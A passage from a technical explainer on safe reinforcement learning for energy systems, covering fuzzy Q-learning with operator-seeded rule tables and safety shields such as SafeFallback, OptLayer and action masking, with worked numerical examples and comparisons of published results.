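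Fuzzy Q-learning often works in practice, though the rules it learns can be strange. Głowaty used it to balance a ball on a tilting beam, with 25 rules and five candidate angles. The task is symmetrical, so the rules for a ball on the left should mirror those for a ball on the right. But after 1,000 trials, the original algorithm had learned to tilt the beam by the same angle in the same direction whether a motionless ball was slightly left or slightly right of centre. The controller still performed well. An engineer reading the table of rules would at least notice this problem, whereas no one could spot it by reading a neural network's weights.

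### Seeding the table with an operator's rules

Nothing in the algorithm requires the q-values to start at zero. If the operator already has a rule table, the designer can give the operator's conclusion in each row a higher starting value than its rivals. For the battery, the seeded table is

| Rule | −50 kW | 0 kW | +50 kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge is low | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Charge is high | 2 | 0 | 0 |

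With exploration off, the agent's output exactly matches that of the operator's fuzzy controller at every level of charge. There is no cloning error because the designer copied the rules themselves rather than a log of their behaviour. The operator can also fill in only the rows they are sure about. Jamshidi and colleagues recommend this when knowledge is partial and expect it to speed up learning.

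The experiments here don't test that expectation, although it is reasonable. Jamshidi and colleagues started their table at zero, as did Boumehraz and colleagues. *Gradient-Based Neuroplastic Adaptation for Concurrent Optimization of Neuro-Fuzzy Networks* (2025) notes that fuzzy logic was originally combined with reinforcement learning to shorten training by using existing control knowledge. It adds that early methods, including fuzzy Q-learning, assumed that experts could supply the fuzzy sets and rules by hand.

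The exploration rate can cancel the benefit of a seed. In one of their exploration schedules, Jamshidi and colleagues began with ε = 1, so every pick was random, and then kept ε at 0.2. An agent that begins with ε = 1 ignores its seeded values during that first phase. Because the algorithm explores separately for each rule, the chance of at least one random pick rises with the number of rules firing. With ε = 0.1 and two rules firing, this happens in 19% of steps. With ε = 0.2 and four rules firing, as can happen with two inputs, it happens in 59%. At 62% charge, a single random pick of +50 kW for the "high" rule changes the output from −20 kW to +50 kW.

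The size of the seed also matters, and it is easy to get wrong. Rewards at the example site are negative. Suppose r = −1 at every step and, for simplicity, one rule fires alone for several steps. Its seeded value falls from 2 to 1.4, then 0.83, 0.29 and −0.23. After four steps, or one hour, the operator's conclusion has a lower value than the untried candidates, which start at 0, so the agent begins trying those instead. This happens even if the operator's rule is good, because when rewards are negative, 0 is higher than any candidate can achieve.

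The remedy is to set the initial Q-values on the same scale as the real returns. A constant reward of −1 per step with γ = 0.9 gives a return of −10, so the designer could start the operator's conclusion at −10 and its alternatives at −12. The old controller's logs are a good source for the first value. The designer must then judge how large to make the gap, based on how much evidence the agent should need before it departs from the rule.

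### Microgrids and fuel-cell cars

In *Fuzzy Q-Learning for multi-agent decentralized energy management in microgrids*, Kofinas, Dounis and Vouros (2018) applied the method to a microgrid with no connection to the main grid. Solar panels, a fuel cell and a diesel generator supplied the power. A building, a desalination plant and an electrolyser (which uses electricity to make hydrogen) consumed it, and a battery bank stored the surplus. Components had their own agents rather than sharing one agent for the whole site. The agents learned independently and coordinated by sharing state variables.

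Splitting the problem among several agents keeps the tables small. If five devices have five candidate outputs each, a single agent must compare 5⁵ = 3,125 combinations in every rule, while five separate agents compare 25 candidates between them. However, each agent must then learn while the other four are also changing their behaviour. Two agents can each make a sensible choice and together leave the site short of power. Kofinas and colleagues report that the combined system secured the supply and made the microgrid more reliable.

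*Fuzzy Q-Learning-Based Approach for Real-Time Energy Management of Home Microgrids* (Salari, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2023) applies the same arrangement of independent agents with shared state variables to a home with solar panels, storage and an electric car. In simulation, the approach lowered the electricity price by 10%, improved storage health by 35.67% and raised the use of solar power to charge the car by 8% at peak demand.

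The design is easiest to see in a hydrogen car, where a small battery covers sudden changes in load because the fuel cell responds slowly. A controller decides how much power each supplies. In *A Lifetime Extended Energy Management Strategy for Fuel Cell Hybrid Electric Vehicles*, Guo, Li and Outbib (2023) gave their agent two inputs, the power the motor demands and the battery's charge. Power demand had seven fuzzy sets, centred on values from −50 to 50 kW (negative when braking), and charge had five, centred on values from 20% to 80%. Each of the 35 combinations is a rule with eight candidates for the fuel cell's output (0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 kW), so the whole policy fits in 280 numbers.

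The reward subtracted the hydrogen used and a penalty for deviations in the battery's charge from a reference level. A second version also penalised starting the fuel cell, because frequent starts wear it out. Each agent trained on 1,000 simulated runs of a standard urban driving cycle, and training took 15 to 17 minutes on a laptop processor. The agent trained with the start penalty started the fuel cell much less often and ended the test drive with the battery at 48.95%, compared with 48.05% for the other agent.

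Guo and colleagues then started that agent with the battery at 25%, 50% or 75% and repeated the drive. By the tenth cycle, all three runs had reached the same pattern, using 348 grams of hydrogen per 100 km. On a European driving cycle that was new to the agent, they settled at 361 grams. These results are good evidence that the learned policy is stable, at least in simulation. They don't show whether learning improves on an engineer's rule table, because the study compared the agent with another learning agent instead.

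Guo, Li and Outbib also found a weakness in the method. Step 4 takes the highest q-value in each rule, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Their *An Unbiased Fuzzy Double Q-Learning based Energy Management* uses two tables and updates one of them, chosen at random, at each step. One table selects the best conclusion and the other supplies its value, so a chance overestimate in one is less likely to affect the result. This could matter a good deal for a seeded table, where an overestimated new conclusion could displace an operator's sound rule.

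Energy researchers still use these ideas. In *Enhancing energy management in battery electric vehicles*, Ariche, Boulghasoul and colleagues (2025) built a fuzzy Q-learning controller for battery cars. Ariche's thesis, *Système Intelligent pour l'optimisation de la Répartition d'Energie dans les véhicules électriques*, describes a system in which several cooperating agents divide a car's energy among consumers such as the motor and the air conditioning. It reports significant efficiency gains on real-world driving scenarios, particularly in cold weather and on highly variable urban routes.

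In *Comparative evaluation and architectural enhancement*, Meliani, El Attafi and colleagues (2026) tune a microgrid's fuzzy battery controller with a genetic algorithm instead of Q-learning. The algorithm breeds many versions of the controller and keeps the best. If the search runs in simulation, the rules can be finalized before the plant uses them, so an engineer can check them just once. Jamshidi and colleagues had rejected this approach for their servers because each candidate needs many trials and the search has to restart when conditions change. For a plant that a bad trial could damage, occasionally repeating the search in simulation may be a smaller problem than learning on the plant itself.

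A third option is to learn from logged data. In *A Self-Organizing Neuro-Fuzzy Q-Network*, Hostetter, Abdelshiheed and colleagues generate the rules automatically and train them offline, so the method needs neither an expert nor live exploration. However, it doesn't start from the operator's rules, and gaps in the log remain a problem, as in any offline learning.

### Fuz-RL

*Fuz-RL* (Wan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses *fuzzy measures*, a way of weighting uncertainties, to make safe reinforcement learning more robust to disturbances. Despite the similar name, it is a different method from fuzzy Q-learning, which it cites as separate, earlier work. It uses no operator's rules, so there is no table to seed.

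An ordinary probability is additive: the weight of two separate possibilities together is the sum of their weights. A fuzzy measure m can give the pair more than the sum, to reflect that sensor noise and a worn actuator may do more harm together than they do apart. Wan and colleagues use the form

m(A and B together) = m(A) + m(B) + λ · m(A) · m(B)

If mild disturbances have a weight of 0.3, severe ones 0.4, and both together 1, then λ = 2.5. Suppose a state is worth 10 under mild disturbances and 4 under severe ones. The method combines these values with a *Choquet integral*, which in this case gives the unassigned weight of 0.3 to the worse outcome, so the result is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. Dividing the unassigned weight in proportion to the original two weights would have given about 6.6. The agent therefore learns from deliberately pessimistic estimates, which are lower for state values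 and higher for safety costs.

Wan and colleagues added Fuz-RL to three existing safe-learning algorithms and tested them on simulated cart-and-pole, drone and navigation tasks, none of them in energy. Safety and control both improved under noisy observations, disturbed actions and altered dynamics. The source of the gain is less clear, because the paper describes the network that sets the separate weights as ending in a softmax, a function whose outputs always add up to one. This makes λ zero and the fuzzy measure an ordinary probability. The constraint is soft in any case, so Fuz-RL could improve an agent behind a shield but could not replace the shield.

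### What a rule table cannot guarantee

In fuzzy Q-learning, the output is a weighted average of conclusions from a fixed list, so it always lies between the smallest and largest of them. Like the bound on a learned correction, this limits the action however badly the agent learns, but it implies very little about the state of the plant.

In Guo and colleagues' car, the fuel cell's output always stayed between 0 and 100 kW, but early in training some runs ended before the drive was over because the battery had reached its limit. The battery holds only about 1.6 kWh. With the car standing still and the fuel cell at 100 kW, a half-charged battery would be full in about half a minute, ignoring losses.

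In simple cases, a designer can do better by giving different rules different lists of actions. Suppose the 200 kWh battery must stay above 20%, and the "low" rule may only rest or charge. Only the "high" rule can then discharge the battery, and its firing strength shrinks to zero as the charge approaches 20%. Even if that rule always picks −50 kW, the charge falls by at most about a tenth of its remaining distance to the limit each quarter-hour, so it never reaches 20%. This requires an accurate charge reading and that nothing but the agent draws on the battery. It would not have worked in the car, where the battery has to supply or absorb any difference between the power demanded and the fuel cell's output.

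The agent can also unlearn seeded rules that had good starting values. Suppose the operator keeps the battery at least half full in case of a power cut. On ordinary days this rule costs money, because the agent could have sold that energy at the evening peak. The rule helps only in a power cut, and there may be none during training, in which case the agent will unlearn the rule, which is correct given its rewards. Rules that rarely fire are less likely to be unlearned, because the algorithm changes a q-value only when its rule fires. The operator's instructions for a rare fault will still be in the table years later, whereas further training of a neural network can change its behaviour in situations it hasn't met for a long time.

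The number of rules limits the method in practice, because each combination of fuzzy sets needs its own rule and the total multiplies with each input. Jamshidi and colleagues had two inputs with three sets each, so they needed nine rules and, with five candidates per rule, 45 q-values. The example site's agent receives nine inputs. With three sets each, the table would have 3⁹ = 19,683 rules, too many for an operator to fill in. Hardware may set a lower limit. *Enhanced power management in PV-Integrated hybrid energy storage systems* notes in a table of earlier work that a fuzzy energy manager with 27 rule scenarios may already be too heavy for low-power embedded controllers. The method therefore suits a single device with two or three inputs better than a whole site.

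Exploration is also harder in slow plants. Głowaty points out that a random action lasting a single step has almost no effect on a system with inertia, so the agent learns almost nothing from it. He therefore held each random action for 15 to 30 steps, which is harmless on a simulated beam. In a heating plant with fifteen-minute steps, this would mean holding a random set-point for four to seven hours, which makes exploration more dangerous as well as more informative.

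### Where the shield attaches

A shield belongs between steps 2 and 4, after the algorithm has computed the weighted output and before the plant receives it. The shield receives only a number, here −20 kW, and would treat it the same way if a neural network had produced it. Jamshidi and colleagues included a component of this kind in their system and called it a policy enforcer. It passed a change on only after checking that the proposed number of servers was between one and seven and that the system was in a stable state. Where several agents run one microgrid, the shield has to come after all of them, since the danger may come from their combined output.

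An override complicates the learning step. Suppose the shield changes −20 kW to 0 and the reward is still 1. If the agent updates its table as usual, the two conclusions rise to about 2.12 and 2.28 for a discharge that never took place. Skipping the update avoids this error, but the agent will propose −20 kW again the next time. The agent can also be taught to avoid the boundary by subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the shield steps in, even though the blocked action never reached the plant.

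The seeded table can also serve as a backup controller. Before learning starts, the designer can save a read-only copy of the operator's rules, and the shield can switch to that copy when it rejects the agent's action. The two controllers use the same inputs, fuzzy sets and code, so running the copy takes almost no extra computation, but a faulty sensor would give both wrong inputs. The copy is no safer than the original rules. If operators used to intervene manually during faults, someone has to write those interventions into the table first.

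## How does a shield check the next action against bounds?

The simplest shield is an ordinary thermostat that can overrule the agent. In *Residential Demand Response Applications Using Batch Reinforcement Learning*, Ruelens, Claessens and colleagues (2015) put one between simulated household devices and the agents that ran them to move electricity use towards cheap hours.

### A thermostat with the last word

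The heat pump in their simulation draws up to 3 kW. Every quarter of an hour the agent requests a power u, and the backup controller compares the indoor temperature T with two limits:

- If T is 19 °C or lower, the heat pump runs at 3 kW, whatever the agent requested.
- If T is between 19 and 23 °C, the heat pump runs at u.
- If T is 23 °C or higher, the heat pump stays off.

The same rule applies to an electric water heater, but it uses the heater's charge instead of the temperature. The heater's 2.3 kW element switches on at 30% charge or less and off at 100%.

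The agent isn't given these settings, but it can measure how much power the device drew. Each stored transition contains both the requested power and the actual power, and the program calculates the cost of the step from the actual power and the price. Suppose the room is at 19 °C, the agent requests no power and the backup runs the heat pump at 3 kW for 15 minutes. That uses 0.75 kWh, which costs 15 cents at 20 cents per kWh. If the program used the requested power instead, the calculated cost would be zero, and the agent would learn to let the room cool to 19 °C and leave the heating to the backup.

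Over 80 simulated days, the heat-pump agent cut the electricity bill by 19% compared with a thermostat that switched on at 19 °C and off at 20 °C. The agent used 4% more energy, so the saving came from buying electricity when it was cheaper. It had perfect forecasts of outdoor temperature and sunshine, which would not be available in a real house.

This backup checks the current temperature but does not predict the effect of the requested action. At 19.1 °C it allows a request for zero power, and the room may be below 19 °C by the next reading. In a house, raising the lower limit by the amount the room can cool in 15 minutes would solve this. But the heat balance at the example site depends directly on the set-points the agent is about to send, so the shield must calculate the action's effect before the plant receives it.

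### SafeFallback: replace the action

Ceusters and colleagues built SafeFallback around one such calculation. At every step the shield adds up the heat that the proposed set-points would produce and tests

| Q_boiler + Q_heat pump + Q_combined unit + Q_store − Q_demand | ≤ tolerance

If the test passes, the plant receives the agent's action. If it fails, the plant receives the priority rule's action.

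The shield needs a way to convert set-points into heat. This is complicated by the fact that a heat pump's output varies with the temperatures on both sides of it. The group fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) to past data for each machine, with average errors between 4 and 13 kW. The shield needs no price forecast or model of the rest of the site. It doesn't check the machines' power limits either, because the agent's action scale ends at those limits, and the grid connection balances the electricity.

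Suppose heat demand is 1.2 MW and the agent proposes 0.5 MW from the heat pump and 0.5 MW from the combined heat and power unit, with the boiler off. The paper sets its tolerance at 15% of total demand over the evaluation period, but 15% of present demand is easier to follow:

tolerance = 0.15 × 1.2 = 0.18 MW
mismatch = | 1.0 − 1.2 | = 0.20 MW

The mismatch is too large, so the shield discards the whole proposal and the priority rule takes over. Because demand is above 1 MW, the rule runs the combined unit at its full 1.0 MW and the boiler at 0.2 MW. The shield would have accepted a proposal of 1.05 MW, even though the site would still have been 0.15 MW short.

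The boiler can only just do this, because its minimum output is 10% of 2 MW, or 0.2 MW. At a demand of 1.1 MW, the rule would set it to 0.1 MW, which it can't deliver. Whether it then stays off or runs at its minimum, the mismatch is 0.1 MW, or 9% of demand, which is acceptable here. But SafeFallback never tests the backup's own action, so someone has to work through cases like this beforehand.

### GiveSafe: ask again

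The same paper describes a second method, GiveSafe, for sites without a usable backup. When an action fails the test, GiveSafe sends nothing to the plant. The agent receives a penalty and proposes another action for the same state, and this repeats until a proposal passes.

An untrained agent may need several tries to propose an action that passes. Suppose each machine's output is drawn evenly and independently from its range, ignoring minimum outputs. At a demand of 1.2 MW, about 12% of proposals would fall between 1.02 and 1.38 MW and pass, so the agent would need between eight and nine tries on average. After training it needs fewer. However, many agents, including the type used here, choose the same action every time they meet the same state unless the program adds exploration noise. With the noise off and learning stopped, an agent whose action fails the test would keep proposing the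 same action indefinitely. A real installation would therefore need a limit on the number of tries and a backup controller to take over when the agent reaches it.

If the agent chooses from a short list, the shield can avoid the repetition by checking the whole list first and removing the unsafe entries. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls this *action masking*. Suppose the agent would pick five battery settings with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the first would break a limit. The mask sets its probability to zero and divides the others by their sum, 0.6, so the second setting's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.5. Masking is much harder with continuous set-points, because the shield has to describe the whole safe set in advance instead of testing one point.

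### OptLayer: move to the nearest safe action

SafeFallback discarded a proposal that was only 0.02 MW outside the tolerance. *Action projection* keeps as much of the proposal as it can. Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, developed a projection method for a robot arm, and Ceusters and colleagues adapted it to the energy site. If ã is the agent's proposal, OptLayer finds the action x that solves

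minimise ½‖x − ã‖²  subject to  Gx ≤ h  and  Ax = b

Each row of G and h contains one limit, such as a maximum power, and each row of A and b contains one exact requirement, such as a balance. Because the objective is quadratic and the limits are linear, this is a *quadratic program*, which standard solvers handle quickly. On the robot, the solver typically converged in about five iterations and added 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond step.

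In the heating example without the boiler and the heat store, x₁ and x₂ are the outputs of the heat pump and the combined unit in megawatts. The proposed action is (0.5, 0.5) and the limit is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1.02. The nearest point that satisfies the limit is (0.51, 0.51). Raising one machine alone by 0.02 MW would also satisfy it, but the sum of squared changes would be 0.0004 instead of 0.0002. Squaring penalizes one large change more than two small ones with the same total, so projection tends to spread a correction over all the machines. The calculation doesn't include prices, so the nearest safe action may well be expensive.

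Projection also requires formulas from which the solver can calculate how the heat output changes with each set-point. A random forest can't provide this because its output moves in jumps, so Ceusters and colleagues gave OptLayer simpler linear formulas. Machines that can switch off add yes-or-no variables to the program, which makes it slower to solve. Before training, a simulated step on a laptop took 0.23 seconds on average and 6.4 seconds at worst with OptLayer, compared with 0.04 and 0.14 seconds with SafeFallback. Both are fast enough for a controller that acts every fifteen minutes, but OptLayer in this form would be too slow for one that acts every second.

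### OptLayerPolicy: project small errors, replace large ones

A random proposal can be so far from sensible that its nearest safe neighbour isn't sensible either. In Ceusters, Putratama and colleagues (2023), *An adaptive safety layer with hard constraints for safe reinforcement learning*, the shield therefore measures the correction first:

d = min ½‖x − ã‖²  over all safe actions x

OptLayerPolicy sends the plant the projected action if d is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, it uses the priority rule.

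This example uses the same two machines and an illustrative threshold of 0.01. The proposal (0.5, 0.5) needs an extra 0.01 MW from each machine, so d = 0.0001, which is below the threshold, and the shield projects the proposal. A proposal of 0.25 MW from the heat pump and 0.5 MW from the combined unit is 0.27 MW short of the limit. Each machine would have to produce 0.135 MW more, so d = 0.018, which is above the threshold, and the shield switches to the priority rule.

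OptLayerPolicy can also enforce an exact heat balance because it calculates the correction. SafeFallback can't do this and needs a tolerance, because set-points on a continuous scale almost never add up to exactly the demand. Without a tolerance, nearly every proposal would fail and the fallback rule would run the site almost all the time.

### How the methods compared

In the 2022 experiment, each shielded method trained for fifteen simulated years, as did the unshielded agent. The results are averages over five runs, tested on one simulated week. The score compares total losses, which combine the energy bill with a penalty for heat mismatch. The unshielded agent scores 100% after training, and larger losses give lower scores, so 94.6% means a loss about 5.7% larger than the unshielded agent's. The deviation is the heat mismatch as a share of demand.

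| Method | Score before training | Score after training | Deviation before | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 35.5% | 100.0% | 146.0% | 21.0% |
| SafeFallback | 94.6% | 102.9% | 7.0% | 10.1% |
| GiveSafe | 82.8% | 98.2% | 15.0% | 10.0% |
| OptLayer | 77.8% | 104.0% | 15.6% | 10.4% |

The large differences are in the first column. The unshielded agent needed about 85,000 steps, nearly two and a half years, to reach the score that SafeFallback had on the first day. OptLayer started with the lowest score of the three shields and overtook SafeFallback after about ten months.

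The differences after training are small, and the averages come without a measure of spread. The comparison was also uneven. Ceusters and colleagues ran OptLayer with learning settings they had tuned for SafeFallback, which may have hurt OptLayer's performance. OptLayer also used the cruder heat formulas, which they blame for its initial breach of the 15% limit. When they gave SafeFallback simple formulas too, its initial deviation rose from 7.0% to 7.6% and its score fell by nearly two points. The formulas therefore affect the results, but this experiment doesn't suggest they explain the whole initial gap.

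SafeFallback's deviation increased with training. Before training, the priority rule chose most of the actions, and it targets exactly the heat demanded. As the agent learned to propose actions that pass the check, it controlled more of the steps, and it saves money by producing slightly too little heat. The 2023 paper reports that all the shielded agents tend to push the site towards the limit of the heat balance and exploit any remaining errors in the shield's formulas, so a tolerance meant as an emergency margin can become the normal operating point.

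In the 2023 experiment, training lasted ten simulated years, again with five runs per method. This time OptLayer and OptLayerPolicy had to meet the demand exactly, as far as their formulas could predict it.

| Method | Score before training | Score after training | Deviation before | Deviation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 35.7% | 100.0% | 146.0% | 22.3% |
| SafeFallback | 95.3% | 102.8% | 7.0% | 9.9% |
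| OptLayer | 86.1% | 103.4% | 8.0% | 6.1% |
| OptLayerPolicy | 92.4% | 103.2% | 7.4% | 6.2% |
| Priority rule alone | 97.2% | – | 6.3% | – |

The simulation causes a deviation of about 5% because it leaves out the PID loops that would normally correct small errors, so 6% is close to the best possible. OptLayerPolicy started well above OptLayer and finished level with it. A version that also improved its own heat formulas from data reached 104.9%. SafeFallback learned the most slowly, and the other shielded methods overtook it after about 5,000 steps, or less than two months. This is probably because its rule replaces different rejected proposals with the same action, so the agent repeatedly collects the same experience, whereas projection usually turns them into different actions.

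### Why a random agent already scores 94.6%

With SafeFallback, the random agent rarely controls the site. If only about 12% of random proposals pass at a demand of 1.2 MW, the priority rule controls the other 88% of steps. The rule alone scores 97.2%, and the random proposals that pass lower the score by about two points.

The scoring method also makes it look better than it is. Any controller that heats the buildings has to buy a lot of gas and electricity, so much of the loss is unavoidable and competent controllers get similar scores. The unshielded random agent scores so badly because it produces more than twice the heat demanded.

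Comparing the trained agents with the old priority rule is more informative. In the 2023 figures, after ten simulated years of learning, the SafeFallback agent's loss is 5.5% below the rule's, and OptLayer's is 6.0% below. That reduction may be worthwhile on a large energy bill, but it is far less impressive than the rise from 35.5% to 102.9% that a quick reading of the tables suggests.

The agent may have underused the site's storage. In the 2022 experiment, the group tuned SafeFallback's discount factor to 0.7, so a euro saved one hour later counts for 24 cents and a euro saved six hours later counts for almost nothing. Most of the saving probably came from running the cheapest machines at each moment rather than from filling the battery and the hot-water store for the evening.

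### What the agent learns from a refused action

After an override there are two actions, the one the agent proposed and the one the plant carried out, but only one reward r and one next state. In the heating example, the agent proposed 0.5 MW each from the heat pump and the combined unit, but the plant ran the combined unit at 1.0 MW and the boiler at 0.2 MW. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four options for what the program should store.

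| Option | Stored action | Stored reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | proposal | r |
| Adaption penalty | proposal | r − c |
| Safe action | executed action | r |
| Both | proposal, and separately the executed action | r − c for the proposal, r for the executed action |

The naive option hides the override from the agent, so the agent wrongly credits its own proposal with the result of the shield's action, as in the fuzzy Q-learning example. Every proposal that the shield would refuse in this state then looks equally good to the agent, whether it is 0.02 MW or 2 MW outside the tolerance, so the agent has no reason to move towards the boundary and cannot tell where it is. This wastes experience but does no damage while the shield is running. If someone later removes the shield because the agent seems reliable, the agent will still make the proposals that the shield used to catch.

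SafeFallback and OptLayerPolicy store both the refused proposal and the rule's action. The two records share the same next state and the same reward r, except that the proposal's record subtracts a penalty c. Here c is 1, equivalent to ten euros of energy cost, so the agent learns that the proposal is worth 1 less than the rule's action. It doesn't learn what the proposal would have done, because the stored next state comes from the rule's action, which kept the site warm. The penalty is also the same whether the proposal was slightly or far outside the bounds.

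GiveSafe can't store a real next state because the proposed action hasn't been carried out. Instead, it records that the site stayed in the same state and the agent received a reward of −50, or −40 if the proposal ran the combined unit above a set level. The designers made the penalty smaller in that case to hint at which machine the agent should use.

OptLayer's original penalty grows with the size of the violation. It takes the amount by which the proposal breaks each limit, after scaling every limit to the same length. For the single limit in the heating example, that is

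0.02 / √2 = 0.014 for the proposal (0.5, 0.5)
0.27 / √2 = 0.19 for the proposal (0.25, 0.5)

With one limit, this equals the straight-line distance to the nearest safe action. The agent can therefore learn that the first proposal was nearly right.

Pham and colleagues tested the options on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. The table shows how many practice episodes each agent needed to reach the same average reward.

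| What the agent learned from | Episodes needed |
|---|---|
| Its own actions, with no shield | 5,350 |
| Its proposals, override hidden | 4,950 |
| The corrected actions only | not reached in 7,000 |
| Penalised proposals and corrected actions | 3,250 |

None of the shielded agents ever hit the obstacle in training, while the unshielded agent never properly learned to avoid it. Shielded agents still learned when the override was hidden from them, but revealing it cut the practice needed by about a third. Because the fastest agent had both the penalty and the second record, the experiment can't separate their effects.

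The third option failed because the arm used an *on-policy* method, which assumes that every action it learns from came from its current policy. Early in training, the corrected actions were very different from anything the policy would have chosen. *Off-policy* methods such as Q-learning can learn from actions chosen by any source, and Krasowski and colleagues suggest storing the executed action mainly when using these methods. The energy site used an off-policy method, so SafeFallback can learn from the priority rule's actions without this problem.

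Krasowski and colleagues also compared replacement, projection and masking on two small control tasks, balancing a pendulum and steadying a simulated drone, with five learning algorithms. All three methods kept the system safe. Replacement did best on average, and a penalty for each intervention improved training. At the energy site, however, projection finished slightly ahead of replacement, so neither method can be assumed to be better for a new plant. Krasowski and colleagues also note that projection moves every unsafe proposal to the edge of the safe set, so the agent tries actions at the edge far more often than actions inside it. This weakness matters for heating. In the heating example, every proposal that is too low is moved to exactly 1.02 MW, which leaves no margin if the formula is wrong.

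### Differentiable shields

The agent can learn from a penalty how bad a refused proposal was, but not which way to change it. A *differentiable* shield can provide that direction, because the learning algorithm can calculate how the executed action would respond to a small change in the proposal. OptLayer was built to allow this in 2017. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) use this property to train a simulated four-legged robot.

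Their shield has a single limit of the form a·u ≥ c, so it needs no solver. Leaving out a term for uncertainty, the corrected action is

u* = u⁰ + a · max(0, c − a·u⁰) / ‖a‖²

where u⁰ is the proposal. In the heating example a = (1, 1) and c = 1.02, and the formula gives 0.5 + 0.02/2 = 0.51 MW for each machine, as before.

Calculating through the shield isn't enough by itself. Suppose the agent raises both proposals by 0.005 MW, to (0.505, 0.505). This is an improvement, but the executed action is still (0.51, 0.51), so the reward doesn't change and the agent sees no benefit. Only shifting output from one machine to the other changes what the plant does. Ju and colleagues therefore add an *anticipation loss* to the training objective, the average of

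‖ policy's action − shielded action ‖²

A penalty on the size of the shield's correction shrinks as the proposed action approaches the limit and is zero when the shield has nothing to correct. It gives the agent an incentive to move its proposals toward the limit, even though the reward doesn't change in that direction.

The complete system kept the robot upright under action noise or pushes more often than an unshielded agent or one with a different learned shield. It is unclear how much the anticipation loss contributed, because the main ablation varied how far ahead the shield predicts, not the loss. The constraint is also soft. The limit comes from neural networks that estimate the risk of a fall, and the omitted term makes the correction smaller when those networks disagree. For an energy site, the useful part is the training method, which would also work with a fixed heat-balance limit.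 It would not work with a thermostat or a priority rule as the override, because their output doesn't depend on the proposed action and so gives the algorithm no gradient to follow.

### Heating budgets and gas networks

Of the six power-systems papers that Krasowski and colleagues surveyed, four use projection, one uses replacement and one uses masking. Recent work on heating corrects the agent's action without solving an optimisation problem.

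Jüni, Montazeri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility*, consider a building that has agreed to limit its energy use for a few hours when the grid operator asks. The agent sets the opening of a heat-pump valve. The limit applies to the whole period, which seems to be beyond a shield that checks one action at a time, but their filter turns it into a bound on the next action:

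average allowed per step = energy left in the budget / steps left in the period

With 6 kWh left and eight quarter-hour steps to go, the remaining budget averages 0.75 kWh per step. If the heat pump uses 1 kWh in the next step, 5 kWh remain for seven steps and the average drops to 0.71 kWh. The filter allows some tolerance around the average and adjusts it to the room temperature and the electricity price. This can work because the controller fully determines energy use. As long as the budget isn't spent, closing the valve will keep the building within it.

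In simulations based on data from a Swiss research apartment, the building complied with every request. Energy use and cost were up to 50% lower than with a rule-based controller, and also lower than with the same agent without the filter. The room was outside its comfort range slightly more often. The filter enforces the building's commitment to the grid operator, while tenants' comfort is handled only through the agent's reward.

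In *Secure energy management of multi-energy microgrid*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues address sites where electricity and gas networks interact and the limits are hard to write down. Their method learns a rule for telling secure operation from insecure operation, then corrects the agent's action by solving an optimisation problem with that rule as a constraint. They tested it on a small simulated system (six electrical and seven gas nodes) and a larger one (33 electrical and 20 gas nodes), and report that it respected all the physical limits in both training and testing, at a lower cost than the alternatives. The guarantee can only be as good as the learned rule, which is harder for an engineer to check by hand than a heat balance.

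### Rejecting overloads on a power network

Changing one connection in a transmission network redirects power through all the others, so a shield can simulate an action's result where adding up a few outputs wouldn't be enough. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026), the agent can disconnect one line at a time or do nothing. Before each action, the shield simulates one step and calculates every line's loading, which is the power it carries divided by its thermal limit. If any loading would exceed 0.98, the shield vetoes the action and the agent does nothing in that step.

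The hardest test began with a forced line outage on a small network. Each episode lasted up to 200 steps, and the results are averages over 20 episodes.

| Controller | Steps survived | Highest loading | Vetoes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Agent with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Two-level agent with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

The shield tripled the survival time of the plain agent. But the highest loading averaged 1.14 in those runs, well above the limit that the shield is supposed to enforce. Malik describes safety here as a hard invariant, and these figures contradict that. The probable cause is the replacement. After an outage, a line may already be overloaded or about to become so, and doing nothing leaves it that way. The shield checks the agent's action, but it has no action of its own that would relieve the line. (The paper also describes a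 search for the nearest safe action, but the implementation it documents falls back on doing nothing.)

The two-level agent, which first chooses a goal for the network's layout, survived every episode, and the shield vetoed only one action in four episodes. The agent's success must therefore be due mostly to its better proposals rather than to the shield.

On a much larger network that the agents had never seen, every controller survived all 200 steps, including the plain agent with no shield. The plain agent's highest loading was 0.88, compared with 0.87 for the two-level agent, whose shield vetoed 12.4 actions per episode. The conditions were evidently too easy to reveal whether the shield helps. The results do show that a shield can intervene often without making much difference, so a high intervention rate is poor evidence that it is preventing accidents.

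Malik names the one-step simulation as a limitation, because some overloads build up over several steps. A one-step shield would also allow the eighth fuel increase in Hans and colleagues' simulation, after which no action could save the gas turbine. Krasowski and colleagues avoid this problem by counting an action as safe only if every state it can lead to still offers a safe action. The heat-balance check at the example site doesn't need that condition, because the boiler and the combined unit can meet the next quarter-hour's demand whatever happened in the last one. A turbine that has started to hum, or a network that has just lost a line, may have no safe action left.

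## How does a shield know that the backup can still recover?

An islanded microgrid, one with no connection to the main grid, has 30 kWh in its battery, and the charge must not drop below 20 kWh. Customers draw 40 kW, and the diesel generator takes 15 minutes to start. The agent proposes to leave the generator off for another 15 minutes. That would use 10 kWh and leave exactly 20 kWh, so a shield that checks only one step ahead allows the action. But even if the backup controller then starts the generator immediately, customers use another 10 kWh before it can supply any power, and the battery falls to 10 kWh. To respect the limit, the backup controller had to start the generator while the battery still held 30 kWh.

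An engineer could fix this shield by raising the floor to 30 kWh whenever the generator is off. To find that number, the engineer has to know the load, the start-up time and what the backup will do. In most plants, this calculation involves too many variables to do by hand.

### Recoverable and invariant states

A state is *recoverable* if the backup controller can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. A set of states is *invariant* under a controller if a system that starts in the set stays there while that controller is running.

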